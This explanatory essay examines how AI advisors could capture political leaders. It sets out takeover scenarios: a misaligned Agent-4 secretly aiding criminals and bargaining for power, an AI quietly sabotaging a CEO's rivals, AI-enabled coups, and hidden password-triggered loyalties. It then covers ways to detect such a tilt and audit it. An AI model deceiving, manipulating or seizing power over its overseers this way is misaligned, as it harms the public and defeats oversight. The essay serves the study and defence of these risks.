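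More than a dozen governments start using Agent-4, cautiously at first. It secretly helps criminals and terrorists, because desperate governments will give it more power. Yet Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of a takeover at only 10%, so they settle for a deal that gives them three-quarters of outer space. The US government has a different, honest AI advisor, and the government's decisions improve. Agent-4 does best with leaders who have no comparable system and fear that the United States will leave them behind.

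The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* assumes a power-hungry chief executive and describes how he seizes power with the help of a loyal AI system. Its author considers the scenario one plausible story among a few. The AI slightly sabotages the executive's opponents and slightly tilts the media in his favor, so the takeover relies heavily on the public. An earlier draft had a military coup instead, but the author dropped it, reasoning that a system able to defeat an army could probably find a less heavy-handed method.

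One commenter on the CEO scenario thought it would be hard to shift the balance of power massively without the losers noticing. The commenter guessed that subtle manipulation could multiply the executive's odds by ten at most, which would raise odds of one in a thousand to only about one in a hundred. The commenter found the story more plausible after learning that its AI was supposed to be far better at politics than any human.

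### Scenarios without a captured leader

In Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups, the leader is the one who seizes power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to obey. A president, general or chief executive who could replace them with loyal AI systems could stage a coup without many human supporters. Exclusive access to excellent strategic advice would also help, but it would matter less than being able to replace these people.

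Capture could still happen after a coup. Forethought points out that a leader might stage a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal, and that those systems could later take power themselves. By then the leader would have removed most of the people who could have helped stop them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control without any plot to seize it. In this scenario, politicians still formally make decisions, but they increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. The greater danger is that governments stop needing their citizens. States have had to care about their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labor and military service. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and equipped with automated police would depend less on its citizens, much as some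 oil-rich governments already do.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described a similar future, in which society relies on systems it cannot understand and goes off course "without a drop of malevolence from anyone". This does not meet the definition of capture, because the advice serves nobody's ends in particular.

| Scenario | Who gains power | Main target | Decisive step |
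|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, ending where Agent-4 keeps running | Misaligned AI | Senior US officials | Officials let it build robots and weapons |
| LessWrong essay | Misaligned AI or a hidden principal | One politician | The politician stops trusting an independent aide |
| AI Futures Project, competing AIs | Misaligned AIs | Leaders of countries without advanced AI | Governments adopt Agent-4 for fear of falling behind |
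| AI Futures Project, CEO takeover | A chief executive | The public and the executive's rivals | Many small biases add up |
| Forethought | A president, general or chief executive | The state | The leader no longer needs human supporters |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No one person or AI system | None | States no longer depend on their citizens |

Only the top three rows depend on capturing leaders. Those scenarios can make a chain of events easier to imagine, but they cannot show how likely it is. Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of their story guesswork.

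### Why go to leaders?

Suppose a country with 30 million voters holds a referendum on whether to shut down an AI system, and 51% are in favor. To survive, the system would have to persuade more than 300,000 of them to switch sides. If OpenBrain's committee were deciding instead and leaned 6–4 toward a shutdown, the system could reverse the result by persuading two members.

A human lobbyist would obviously approach a committee rather than the public, because it takes less effort. The choice is less obvious for an AI system that could hold 300,000 conversations at once, so the advantage for the AI of targeting a few leaders must come mostly from something other than saved effort.

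One advantage of influencing leaders is that they decide AI policy. Governments rarely ask voters whether to buy a particular model, require safety tests or shut a system down. President Trump's order against Anthropic removed Claude from several agencies within days. An AI advisor that could influence one such order might gain more from it than from years of improving AI's public image.

Leaders also have to discuss the subjects on which a misaligned AI would want to influence them, while the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment seldom had a chance to raise its subject with voters. A leader's conversations would also be private, whereas researchers and journalists could compare transcripts from 300,000 slanted conversations with voters.

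### Do leaders matter that much?

Capturing a president gains a misaligned AI little if institutions and economic conditions determine what happens anyway. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Jones and Olken tested whether national leaders affect economic growth. Simply comparing growth under different leaders would be misleading, because growth also affects who is in power. For example, coups are less likely when growth is good, and US presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession (*National Leadership and Economic Growth*).

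Jones and Olken studied leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Among 1,108 leaders of 130 countries since the Second World War, 65 died of natural causes and 12 in accidents, according to Kellogg Insight. Economic growth changed more around these deaths than at other times, which suggests that leaders affect it.

A leader one standard deviation better than average adds an estimated 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, which would make an economy about 16% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. The effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders faced fewer constraints.

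The study supports the idea that a few people can change a country's future, but it probably overstates what an advisor could achieve. A leader's death changes who makes every decision, while an advisor may influence only some of them. The study also measures growth rather than AI policy. Its finding about autocracies is the most useful here because it suggests that a misaligned AI would gain most from capturing rulers who need nobody's consent. The same reasoning would apply to a chief executive who controls the company's shares.

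### Better than a world champion

Capturing a leader would also be easier if an AI were more persuasive than the people around that leader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test so far of whether AI is more persuasive than people, although the audience was the general public.

British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again. They did not know whether an AI system or a human was trying to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

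The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasiveness of 275 individual people in their first two studies, and none was more persuasive than the AI average. In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI system raised it by 21 pence.

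The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They produced nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI systems as brief and slow as the debaters, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

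An AI advisor can make far more claims to a minister who talks to it for hours than to one who reads only a two-page summary. Ministers may also know more about an issue than most participants did, and the AI systems' lead over humans was smaller among people with more knowledge (5.4 points) than among those with relatively little (7.0 points). The human persuaders were strangers, so the results may not apply to an aide whom a minister has trusted for twenty years.

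When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading favors an advisor that can return to the same subject every day, although the study did not test whether repeated conversations sustain an effect.

The study doesn't settle whether a misaligned AI would gain more from influencing a few leaders or the public. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in mass persuasion, the number of people reached can matter more than the persuasiveness of each conversation. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. A misaligned AI with that many users might not need to be especially persuasive or to advise a president.

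### Five people at even odds

Important decisions in a democracy usually need the consent of several people. Suppose a misaligned AI wants a country to repeal a law requiring safety tests. The president, a minister and the leaders of two legislative chambers must agree, and a judge must uphold the repeal. If the AI has an even chance of winning over each of them, and their judgments are independent, its chance of winning over all five is (½)⁵, or about 3%.

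Now suppose all five use the same AI advisor. Half the time it finds a convincing argument, which has a 90% chance of winning over each person. The rest of the time its argument is weak and has only a 10% chance with each person. Each person still has a 50% chance of agreeing, but they now tend to agree or refuse together, so the chance of winning over all five rises to about 30%.

| People who must all agree | Chance with independent judgments | Chance with one shared advisor |
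|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 13% | 37% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. Adding people protects a decision much less if they all read the same advice. Using different companies' models would help, though less than it might seem, because rival models often make the same mistakes.

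Veto points protect existing rules, but they can also block new ones. If the safety law did not yet exist and the same five people all had to accept it, a misaligned AI would need to win over only one of them. If it had an even chance with each person and their judgments were independent, it would have a 97% chance of blocking the law. A shared advisor would lower this to about 70%, because the AI's failures to persuade them would also tend to coincide. Many rules for advanced AI do not exist yet, so a misaligned AI trying to avoid regulation could benefit from the checks that usually make governments safer.

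A committee that decides by majority offers less protection than one that must agree unanimously to keep using an AI. If six of the ten members of OpenBrain's committee wanted to stop using Agent-4, the AI could reverse the result by persuading any two of them. With an independent one-in-five chance of persuading each member, it would succeed about 34% of the time. If it needed all six, its chance would be less than one in ten thousand.

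### Rivals, staff, courts and elections

An opponent, a suspicious aide or a rival AI system may expose an AI's failed attempt to persuade a leader. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of winning over the leader and a 5% chance of exposing the AI, and that the AI keeps trying until one of these happens. It will win over a single leader two times out of three. But if exposure ends the whole plan, it will win over five leaders in a row only 13% of the time. Long contact with a leader gives an AI advisor more chances both to succeed and to be caught.

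Staff are an important part of this protection, so turning a politician against an honest aide could matter more than the aide's rank suggests. In the table, losing independent people means moving from the middle column toward the right-hand one. If a misaligned AI got rid of a few skeptical advisors, it might find everyone who remained much easier to influence.

Elections can remove a captured minister but may do little about the AI advisor. A human favorite usually loses influence when the ruler leaves, as Wei Zhongxian did soon after the Tianqi emperor's death. A ministry's AI system may stay and advise the next minister, who will inherit its files and perhaps its reputation. A new government can replace the system, but it needs a reason to.

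Courts are slow. In the dispute over Anthropic, it took about six months after Trump's order for a judge to rule that the government had acted illegally. That delay is tolerable when a court can restore a contract or a job, but it would be much more serious if a captured leader had already given an AI system control of weapons or factories.

### Haven't advisors always been biased?

A LessWrong commenter compared AI advisors to biased human experts, which democracies have survived. The commenter also expected AI developers to stop their systems from speaking freely on the most sensitive questions, such as whether AI is misaligned. The essay's author thought AI advisors would have far more reach than human ones, and agreed that developers would try to restrict them but was unsure whether they would do it well enough.

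The two were also thinking about different systems. The author had in mind AI that outperformed people at every remote job and made AI research a hundred times faster. The commenter usually thought about somewhat weaker systems, but agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to the stronger ones on every strategic question. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what happens as AI systems improve.

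History gives good reason to doubt that slightly biased AI advice would bring down a democracy. Britain and the United States invaded Iraq, a terrible decision based partly on overconfident intelligence, and both remained democracies. But human advisors have usually been biased in different directions, and none advised the president, the opposition, the generals and the courts at the same time, so the record is less reassuring about a single AI system that did.

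The US government has not reached that point, since it can still switch between competing companies' models. The danger the author describes would become more realistic if one company's system were so much better than the rest that officials felt unable to work without it.

### Both routes at once

A misaligned AI might not have to choose between leaders and the public. In *AI 2027*, public anger helps persuade the committee to slow down. If an AI system had calmed the public beforehand, it might have changed the committee's vote without speaking to any of its members. A captured president can also influence the public by repeating an AI system's arguments to millions of people who would never have asked a chatbot about them.

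Influencing leaders and influencing the public also overlap in the emails a politician receives. In the LessWrong essay, some of the constituents' emails that back up the AI advisor are synthetic, and an algorithm has amplified the rest. The AI only has to change what one politician believes the public thinks, not public opinion itself, and this is much easier if it also summarizes the politician's mail.

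Leaders may use AI to influence the public for their own reasons. In the *AI 2027* ending where the committee slows down, people get access to a superhuman AI system with hidden instructions to improve their opinion of AI. The system is not misaligned, but its users have no way of knowing that it has been instructed to influence them. A misaligned system that later replaced it would gain a trusted place in government and a large audience.

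Kulveit and colleagues give a broader reason to expect the two routes to reinforce each other. They argue that the economy, culture and the state can weaken one another's connection to human interests as easily as they can protect it. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers with AI can spend the money on both lobbying and advertising, and the rules it wins from the government can then make it richer. This could happen without any human or AI planning it.

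The two routes can also interfere with each other. A large campaign of online bots might alert journalists and make leaders suspicious of the system behind it, so an AI system that already had a president's trust would have good reason not to try to influence the public. In the scenario with competing AIs, Agent-4 takes that risk after the United States has shut it down and it has little left to lose.

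## How can capture be told apart from good advice, and noticed?

The clearest sign of capture is that the advisor's mistakes keep helping the same party, whereas an honest advisor's mistakes tend to help different parties. A single conversation rarely reveals this pattern, because a good advisor also changes a leader's mind, earns trust and usually has its advice followed.

Suppose an energy minister puts 100 yes-or-no questions to an AI system over a year. It answers 90 correctly, and all ten wrong answers benefit the company that made it, which wants cheap power for its data centers. Without the system, she would have got only 70 right, so she has good reason to defend it against critics, even though ten of her decisions now serve the company.

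### Five criteria and one hard case

The simplest criterion is whose ends the advice serves. Here it serves both parties, so the relationship as a whole doesn't show whether the advisor is captured. The errors are more informative. If each error were equally likely to help or hurt the company, the chance that all ten would help it would be 1 in 1,024. The system is almost certainly tilted toward the company, but not necessarily by design, since a model trained on text that is enthusiastic about data centers could make the same mistakes.

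Disclosure matters because a minister who knows about a tilt in the advice and accepts it is not captured. But a company can't disclose a tilt it has not noticed, and a general warning that the system may reflect its maker's interests would not help her work out which answers to doubt. Disclosure can even make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore paid advisors to make other people overestimate the value of a jar of coins. Advisors exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and their listeners did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

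Philosophers of manipulation often ask whether an influence works through reasons that the person can assess. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage someone's capacity for reflective choice. This test could miss manipulation by the minister's system, which may support its ten wrong answers with arguments as good as those for the other 90. It could also wrongly flag ordinary expert advice, since a minister can't check an engineer's stress calculations and relies on the engineer's record instead.

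The philosopher Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation by the influencer's aim, which is to make people believe, want or feel things that fall short of the influencer's own standards for beliefs, desires and feelings. This definition fits a system with a secret loyalty, which would give the minister an answer it treats as worse, but not a system that has absorbed a mistaken view, because that system gives her the best answer it has.

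Another test is whether the minister would endorse the influence if she learned how it worked, an idea close to John Christman's theory of personal autonomy. This test handles the hard case best, because if someone showed her the full list, she would presumably be glad of the 90 answers and reject the ten. However, she can apply it only after someone has found the tilt. After years with the system, she might also judge it by standards she had picked up from it.

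Finally, a leader's ability to leave an advisor is a better guide to how much harm capture would do than to whether the leader is captured. A patient can't leave the surgeon in the middle of an operation, but that doesn't mean the surgeon has captured him. Tiberius was captured even though he could have left Capri whenever he liked. If the ministry still employs engineers and keeps its files outside the system, the minister can recover from ten bad answers once she discovers them.

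### What would count as proof?

Scholars of regulatory capture have a similar problem, because an agency may help an industry for good reasons. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, propose that anyone who alleges capture should establish three things:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
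- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Earlier writers often accepted weaker evidence of capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have cited the letter as evidence of capture ever since, but it was only a prediction. Others identified who gained from a regulation and inferred that those people had arranged it, although almost any regulation makes someone richer. Carpenter and Moss compare such evidence to a quarrel between a father and son days before the father's murder, which is a reason to investigate the son but not to convict him.

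Their standard is so strict that few cases meet it. They think the former US airline regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, comes closest, but they question even there the evidence that the airlines caused the shift. They accept missing some real cases because they think false diagnoses are more common. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (Yackee, 2022) supports that concern, arguing that organizations are more likely to call a policy process captured when they lose. Ministers may likewise claim capture when a colleague follows a chatbot's advice instead of theirs.

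Engstrom (2013) points out that every claim of capture depends on a difficult judgment about what would have happened if policy had served the public. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that the public interest could be inferred from the laws Congress has passed. The energy minister could create a similar benchmark by writing down her aims before she consults the system.

With the minister's aims written down, the ten errors would meet the first two parts of the standard but not the third, because the company may not know about the tilt. Intent is hard to prove for an AI system, but causation is easier to prove than it is for a regulator. Nobody can rerun the history of the railroad commission with different railroads, but an investigator can ask the same system the minister's question again with a different company as the beneficiary.

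How much proof she needs should depend on what she plans to do. Accusing a company of planting a secret loyalty requires all three parts of the standard. She can switch to another system on much weaker evidence, because switching punishes nobody.

She may not need to switch. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. The minister's case looks like weak capture, because 90 right answers are better than 70, and she could keep the system but stop asking it about electricity for data centers. However, some answers matter more than others, and one wrong answer about a nuclear plant could outweigh 20 extra right ones.

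### Signs that also appear in healthy offices

When a journalist asked how anyone could tell whether a president using AI was still in control, Bryson replied that there is "no simple way to surveil for good use". An observer can look for warning signs, but each can also have an innocent cause.

Suppose, for illustration, that one office in a hundred has a captured leader, and a certain sign appears in 80% of captured offices and 20% of healthy ones. An office with the sign then has only about a 4% chance of being captured. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises this to about 14%. When capture is rare, even fairly good signs will mostly pick out healthy offices.

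Judging by the history of royal favorites, a shrinking circle of advisors suggests capture. But the circle also shrinks in any crisis, when leaders cut meetings to save time and prevent leaks, and Machiavelli even recommended keeping it small. A small circle is more worrying if it stays small after the crisis, or if the people who left were the ones who read the original documents.

Leaders often drop aides for good reasons, such as incompetence or disloyalty. In the LessWrong essay's scenario, dropping the aide is suspicious because the case against the aide came from the AI system that the aide might have questioned. An investigator could ask who first raised the complaint and whether anyone checked it without using the system.

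Another possible sign of capture is that an AI advisor never gives advice against the interests of the company behind it. It should sometimes recommend a competitor's product, or tell a ministry to do a task without AI. If it never does, it may be biased, or the minister may only have asked questions where her interests matched the company's. A biased advisor could also make small concessions to look impartial, much as the enemy in Sobel's model tells the truth until the stakes are high.

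Of the possible signs of capture, rising deference, where the leader accepts more recommendations unchanged, has the most innocent explanations. The system may have improved, or the leader may have learned which questions it answers well. Sycophancy can also raise deference. The rise would be more worrying if it were just as fast on questions whose answers nobody can check as on other questions.

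An office can measure deference more directly by planting errors. Some airport X-ray machines show screeners images of weapons that are not in the bag, to test their attention. With the minister's agreement, her staff could occasionally put a wrong figure in an AI summary, see whether anyone noticed, and correct it before she acted on it.

### Tests that can find a tilt

The most practical test is to ask the same question from opposite sides, as Pradhan and colleagues did. An aide can ask once as a supporter of the gas plant and once as a supporter of the power line, to see whether the system's advice changes to match the aide's position. To check for a hidden beneficiary, the aide could change the plant's owner in the question and see whether the advice changes.

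Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so one pair of conversations proves little. Suppose the system recommends the plant 80% of the time when its maker's business partner owns it and 50% of the time otherwise. An aide would need to ask about 40 times in each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 60% and 50%, the aide would need to ask nearly 400 times in each. A ministry could automate this at little expense, but no human advisor would agree to answer the same question so many times.

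The test can still miss a tilt in the advice. The minister's own account may contain special instructions and months of conversations that a new account lacks, so her staff should test a copy of the system she uses. A system that recognizes a test might also behave better during it.

Scoring past forecasts can reveal capture only if someone first separates the questions that affect the interests of the advisor's maker from the rest. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast made with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. If the minister's system was 90% sure of all 100 answers, and 20 of the questions affected its maker's interests, those 20 would need to be scored separately from the other 80.

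| Questions | Number | Right answers | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker has no stake | 80 | 80 | 0.01 |
| Maker has a stake | 20 | 10 | 0.41 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 0.09 |

The system claimed to be 90% sure of its answers, but it was right only half the time on questions where its maker had a stake. The minister would have scored better on those questions by answering "50%" every time (a Brier score of 0.25). The overall result hides this, because the system was right 90% of the time across all questions, exactly as an honest advisor would be. Someone should decide which questions involve the maker before seeing the results, or they will be tempted to sort them to fit a suspicion. Many policy questions also never get a clear answer, because nobody learns what the rejected option would have done.

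Summaries are easier to check, because the source documents already exist. An official can read a random sample of files in full, list the facts a fair summary would include, and then compare that list with the AI system's summary. The official should check for omissions, and also check the order of the facts and the units used, which both helped to tilt the gas plant summary. A sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one slanted summary if one in ten is slanted, but only an 18% chance if one in a hundred is, so the files behind the biggest decisions need checking every time.

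A model with a secret loyalty that only a password activates would probably pass all these tests. Auditors who can only talk to the model are unlikely to guess the password, so they need access to its training data, its internal workings and a log of who changed it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. The auditors must also be independent of anyone the model might be loyal to, including the government that pays them.

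The easiest safeguard is for leaders to write down a decision and their reasons before consulting an AI advisor. They can then compare the note with their final decision to see how far the advice moved them and in which direction, which gives the evidence of a shift that Carpenter and Moss ask for. Keeping the note private also gives a sycophantic system less to echo. But people get attached to their first answers, and powerful people may already discount advice too much. A leader who never changes a decision after consulting the system is not using its good advice.

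### Who keeps the transcripts?

Most of these tests need a record of what the leader asked, what the system answered and which version answered. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 should provide this for the White House. It gives the government "complete ownership, possession, and control" of presidential records, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* explains. The letter that House Judiciary Democrats sent Trump about Grok is based on this law.

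The Justice Department declared the Act unconstitutional on April 1, 2026, in its opinion *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026). White House lawyers then told staff that they had to save work messages on personal phones only in limited cases, such as when a message was the only record of an official action. On May 20, a federal judge ordered officials to follow the Act, according to *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) by CREW, a watchdog group that brought the case with the Freedom of the Press Foundation. In October, appeals judges pressed the government's lawyer on the limits of a president's authority over his own work documents, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*.

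Even if the Act survives, the public generally can't request a president's records until five years after he leaves office, which is too late to help anyone notice capture while it is happening.

A different law covers federal agencies. In August 2026 the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advised them that using AI does not by itself create a record. A prompt or answer may become one if officials rely on it for a decision, circulate it or save it in an agency system for official business. Answers that nobody acts on are usually not records. An answer that officials use to write a later document may count as an "intermediary" record, which they can destroy once that document exists.

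These rules let officials delete material that an investigator looking for capture would especially want. If a chatbot suggests three options and an official puts them in a memo, the memo is kept, but the prompt that produced them may not be. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that create no records of their AI use shield their decisions from oversight.

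Requests for existing records have had mixed results. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) describes records released in Washington State, from which reporters learned that ChatGPT had written half of a mayor's letter asking the state for funds for a Native American tribe. But the federal housing department refused to release prompts it had used in making policy, and Colorado Springs withheld its mayor's chatbot conversations. Both argued that the law protects officials' internal deliberations. This is a reasonable concern, since officials need to try out bad ideas in private. No US court had published a ruling on officials' chatbot conversations by September 2026.

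Britain's rules are clearer. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence* tells public bodies that the law covers both prompts and answers when staff use AI for work, and that they must search the AI tool itself if it keeps past conversations. But the time needed to search has kept many of these records private. Peter Kyle's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, refused a request for his full ChatGPT history before it released some of his records. Its *Response* (2025) explained that separating his official questions from his personal ones would take more than the legal limit of 24 hours' work. The department offered to release a plain text copy of only the official ones.

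Someone requested four other ministers' official conversations, using nearly the same wording as that offer. In another *Response* (2025), the department said it held the information but refused the request as legally "vexatious", because checking so much material would be too great a burden. It also refused a request covering all British ministers, saying in a third *Response* (2025) that even finding out whether it held such records would cost too much. The Scottish Government told a requester that it had no transcripts because its ministers had confirmed that they did not use AI tools for government business.

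New Zealand's Public Service Commission also had nothing to release when someone asked for the Copilot and ChatGPT transcripts behind its advice to a minister about AI during one week in May 2026. Dirks (2026), in *Official Information Request*, replied that the commission had given the minister no such advice that week and did not use ChatGPT. Outsiders have to trust the agency's answer, though a refusal like this is not a sign of secrecy.

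Publishing transcripts is a poor way to look for capture, because a slanted answer can look reasonable in a newspaper. An independent auditor with confidential access could read the transcripts without exposing private deliberations, and rerun the important questions. The auditor would need the system's version and standing instructions as well as the conversation. Leaders who quote a chatbot in public could at least publish their exact question and the model's name, as Bryson did for an AI-generated picture in one of her talks. If South Korea's president and his critics had done this when they quoted Gemini, anyone could have repeated both questions.

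### Treating AI systems as insiders

Governments already watch for people who misuse their legitimate access. In June 2026 Pistillo and colleagues proposed adding AI models to the US government's insider-risk programs. These programs cover accidental as well as deliberate harm, so an agency would not have to prove that a model intended harm. But most of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover a model that works on classified networks.

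Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where an agency will use it, monitoring it continuously so that the agency can block harmful actions, and adding controls to limit the damage if the model evades both. They also want agencies to define in advance which behavior would lead them to revoke a model's access. Continuous monitoring would suit AI advisors well, because a developer can change a model after it has passed its first test.

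The proposal mainly covers actions such as leaking secrets, sabotage and theft, but an advisor can slant a summary without doing any of these. Ana Montes, one of the human insiders it mentions, spied for Cuba for about 16 years, and for much of that time she analyzed Cuba for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. She pleaded guilty in 2002 to conspiring to pass on secrets, but it is much harder to establish how far she also slanted her analysis. To detect capture, an insider-risk program would have to test a model's advice as well as its actions, for instance with paired questions and sorted forecasts.

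Such a program would also give someone access to everything a leader asks an AI advisor. Those conversations might reveal the leader's doubts, rivals and plans, so whoever monitored them could become a gatekeeper too.

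## Do devil's advocates, red teams and rival advisors protect a leader?

Organized disagreement helps mainly when leaders are willing to listen to it. In experiments, groups that had to argue usually made better decisions than groups that sought consensus, but sincere dissenters improved a group's thinking more than people who were told to disagree. Governments have tried several forms of organized disagreement, and officials have often ignored them or reduced them to a formality.

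### Three ways to organize a disagreement

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the favored view. The Catholic Church created the post in 1587 to oppose candidates for sainthood. It dropped the traditional post in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her.

A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or assessment to find its faults. It works best with its own access to the evidence. If an energy minister gives a devil's advocate only the AI system's two-page summary, the advocate can attack the summary's reasoning but cannot know what it left out. A red team with the full 400-page file could find an engineer's memo on worn turbines that the summary omitted, and call the engineer.

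In the third design, advisors who really want different things argue in front of the leader. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed that a neutral manager organize the debate. The manager makes sure every serious option has an advocate, helps advocates who lack staff or information, and watches for faults in the process. George thought a US president's national security adviser should do this, but should not also recommend policies, defend them in public, carry them out or protect the president's personal power. Kissinger, who held that post when George was writing, combined the roles.

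### Arguing groups and agreeable groups

In 1986 the management researchers David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had small groups of MBA students recommend a strategy for a company in a business case. Some groups sought consensus. In others, half the members played devil's advocate and attacked the other half's plan. A third set used "dialectical inquiry", in which the critics also had to build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. Judges rated the recommendations of both kinds of arguing groups above those of the consensus groups. But members of the consensus groups were happier with the process and accepted their group's decision more readily.

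*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found the same pattern among fast-rising middle managers, with no difference between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy. Practice made decisions better and quicker. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) used a computerized business game instead of a written case, and its participants preferred arguing to consensus. The study had only 24 groups, eight of them made up of managers, so the earlier finding that people dislike these methods of argument is more reliable.

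According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Much of this research compared devil's advocacy with an expert's unchallenged recommendation, which is close to what a leader gets from a single AI advisor.

By 2019 there were 52 studies of structured conflict methods such as devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, found that the experiments favored devil's advocacy, while the case studies of real organizations supported dialectical inquiry. He also noted that the experiments left out leadership, which is a serious gap because a student who criticizes another student's plan is not risking a job. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that groups with a directive leader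 were more likely to seek information that supported what they already favored.

### Does the dissenter have to mean it?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that role-played dissent could bring the benefits of real dissent. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes an experiment in which people discussed compensation for an injury by computer. The options rose in $75,000 steps to more than $525,000, and every participant chose less than $150,000. Some then faced a dissenter who argued for a high award, always with the same arguments. Some of these participants believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had assigned the role.

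People who faced the sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons to support their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to agree with it. The third devil's advocate said the same things as the sincere dissenter and was known to believe them. Yet only the sincere dissenter led people to propose more solutions to a management problem.

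These results don't contradict Schwenk's, because counts of thoughts and solutions don't show whether a decision is right. A devil's advocate can be better than no opposition and still be worse than a real opponent. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) supports that ranking. In its study of 201 employees and managers, groups whose members started with different preferences searched for information more evenly than groups that had only a devil's advocate.

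Real disagreement and a devil's advocate can also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied groups deciding whether to keep putting money into a losing course of action. The tendency to do so fell in groups that had both.

One likely reason sincerity matters is that a sincere objection is itself evidence of a flaw. Suppose one plan in five has a serious flaw, and an honest skeptic objects to 70% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. When the skeptic objects, the chance of a flaw rises from 20% to about 64%. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the objection leaves the chance at 20% until someone examines the argument, which a busy leader may never do.

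### How a challenge becomes a ritual

After US intelligence agencies failed to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, CIA director William Colby wanted "an automatic challenge" built into their work. Marchio (2023) reports in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* that Colby's staff took nearly a year to produce a proposal, based mainly on interviews with the managers whose work the devil's advocate would criticize.

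Some of their objections were reasonable. Many papers had tight deadlines, and role-playing might push the advocate toward extreme positions. One official asked what a policymaker should do with a second opinion that the agencies did not believe. But the staff also noticed that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have a real effect. The effort produced no new office or binding procedure.

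The CIA set up its Red Cell within days of the September 11 attacks in 2001 to write short, deliberately unconventional papers. One that leaked in 2010 discussed how to maintain French and German support for the war in Afghanistan. The Red Cell mostly imagines neglected possibilities rather than checking assessments against their sources. Its existence did not prevent US intelligence agencies from misjudging Iraq's weapons in 2002. Since most of its papers are secret, outsiders cannot tell how often it has changed a decision.

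A review before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound matched the red team design more closely. Analysts who had not worked on the case examined the evidence, and some put the chance that he was there as low as 40%. The CIA's most confident officers put it at about 95%. President Obama treated the odds as roughly even and ordered the raid. Bin Laden was there, so the original analysts were closer to the truth, as specialists often are. Still, the review gave Obama a realistic idea of how uncertain the evidence was before he decided.

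### Four warnings before October 7

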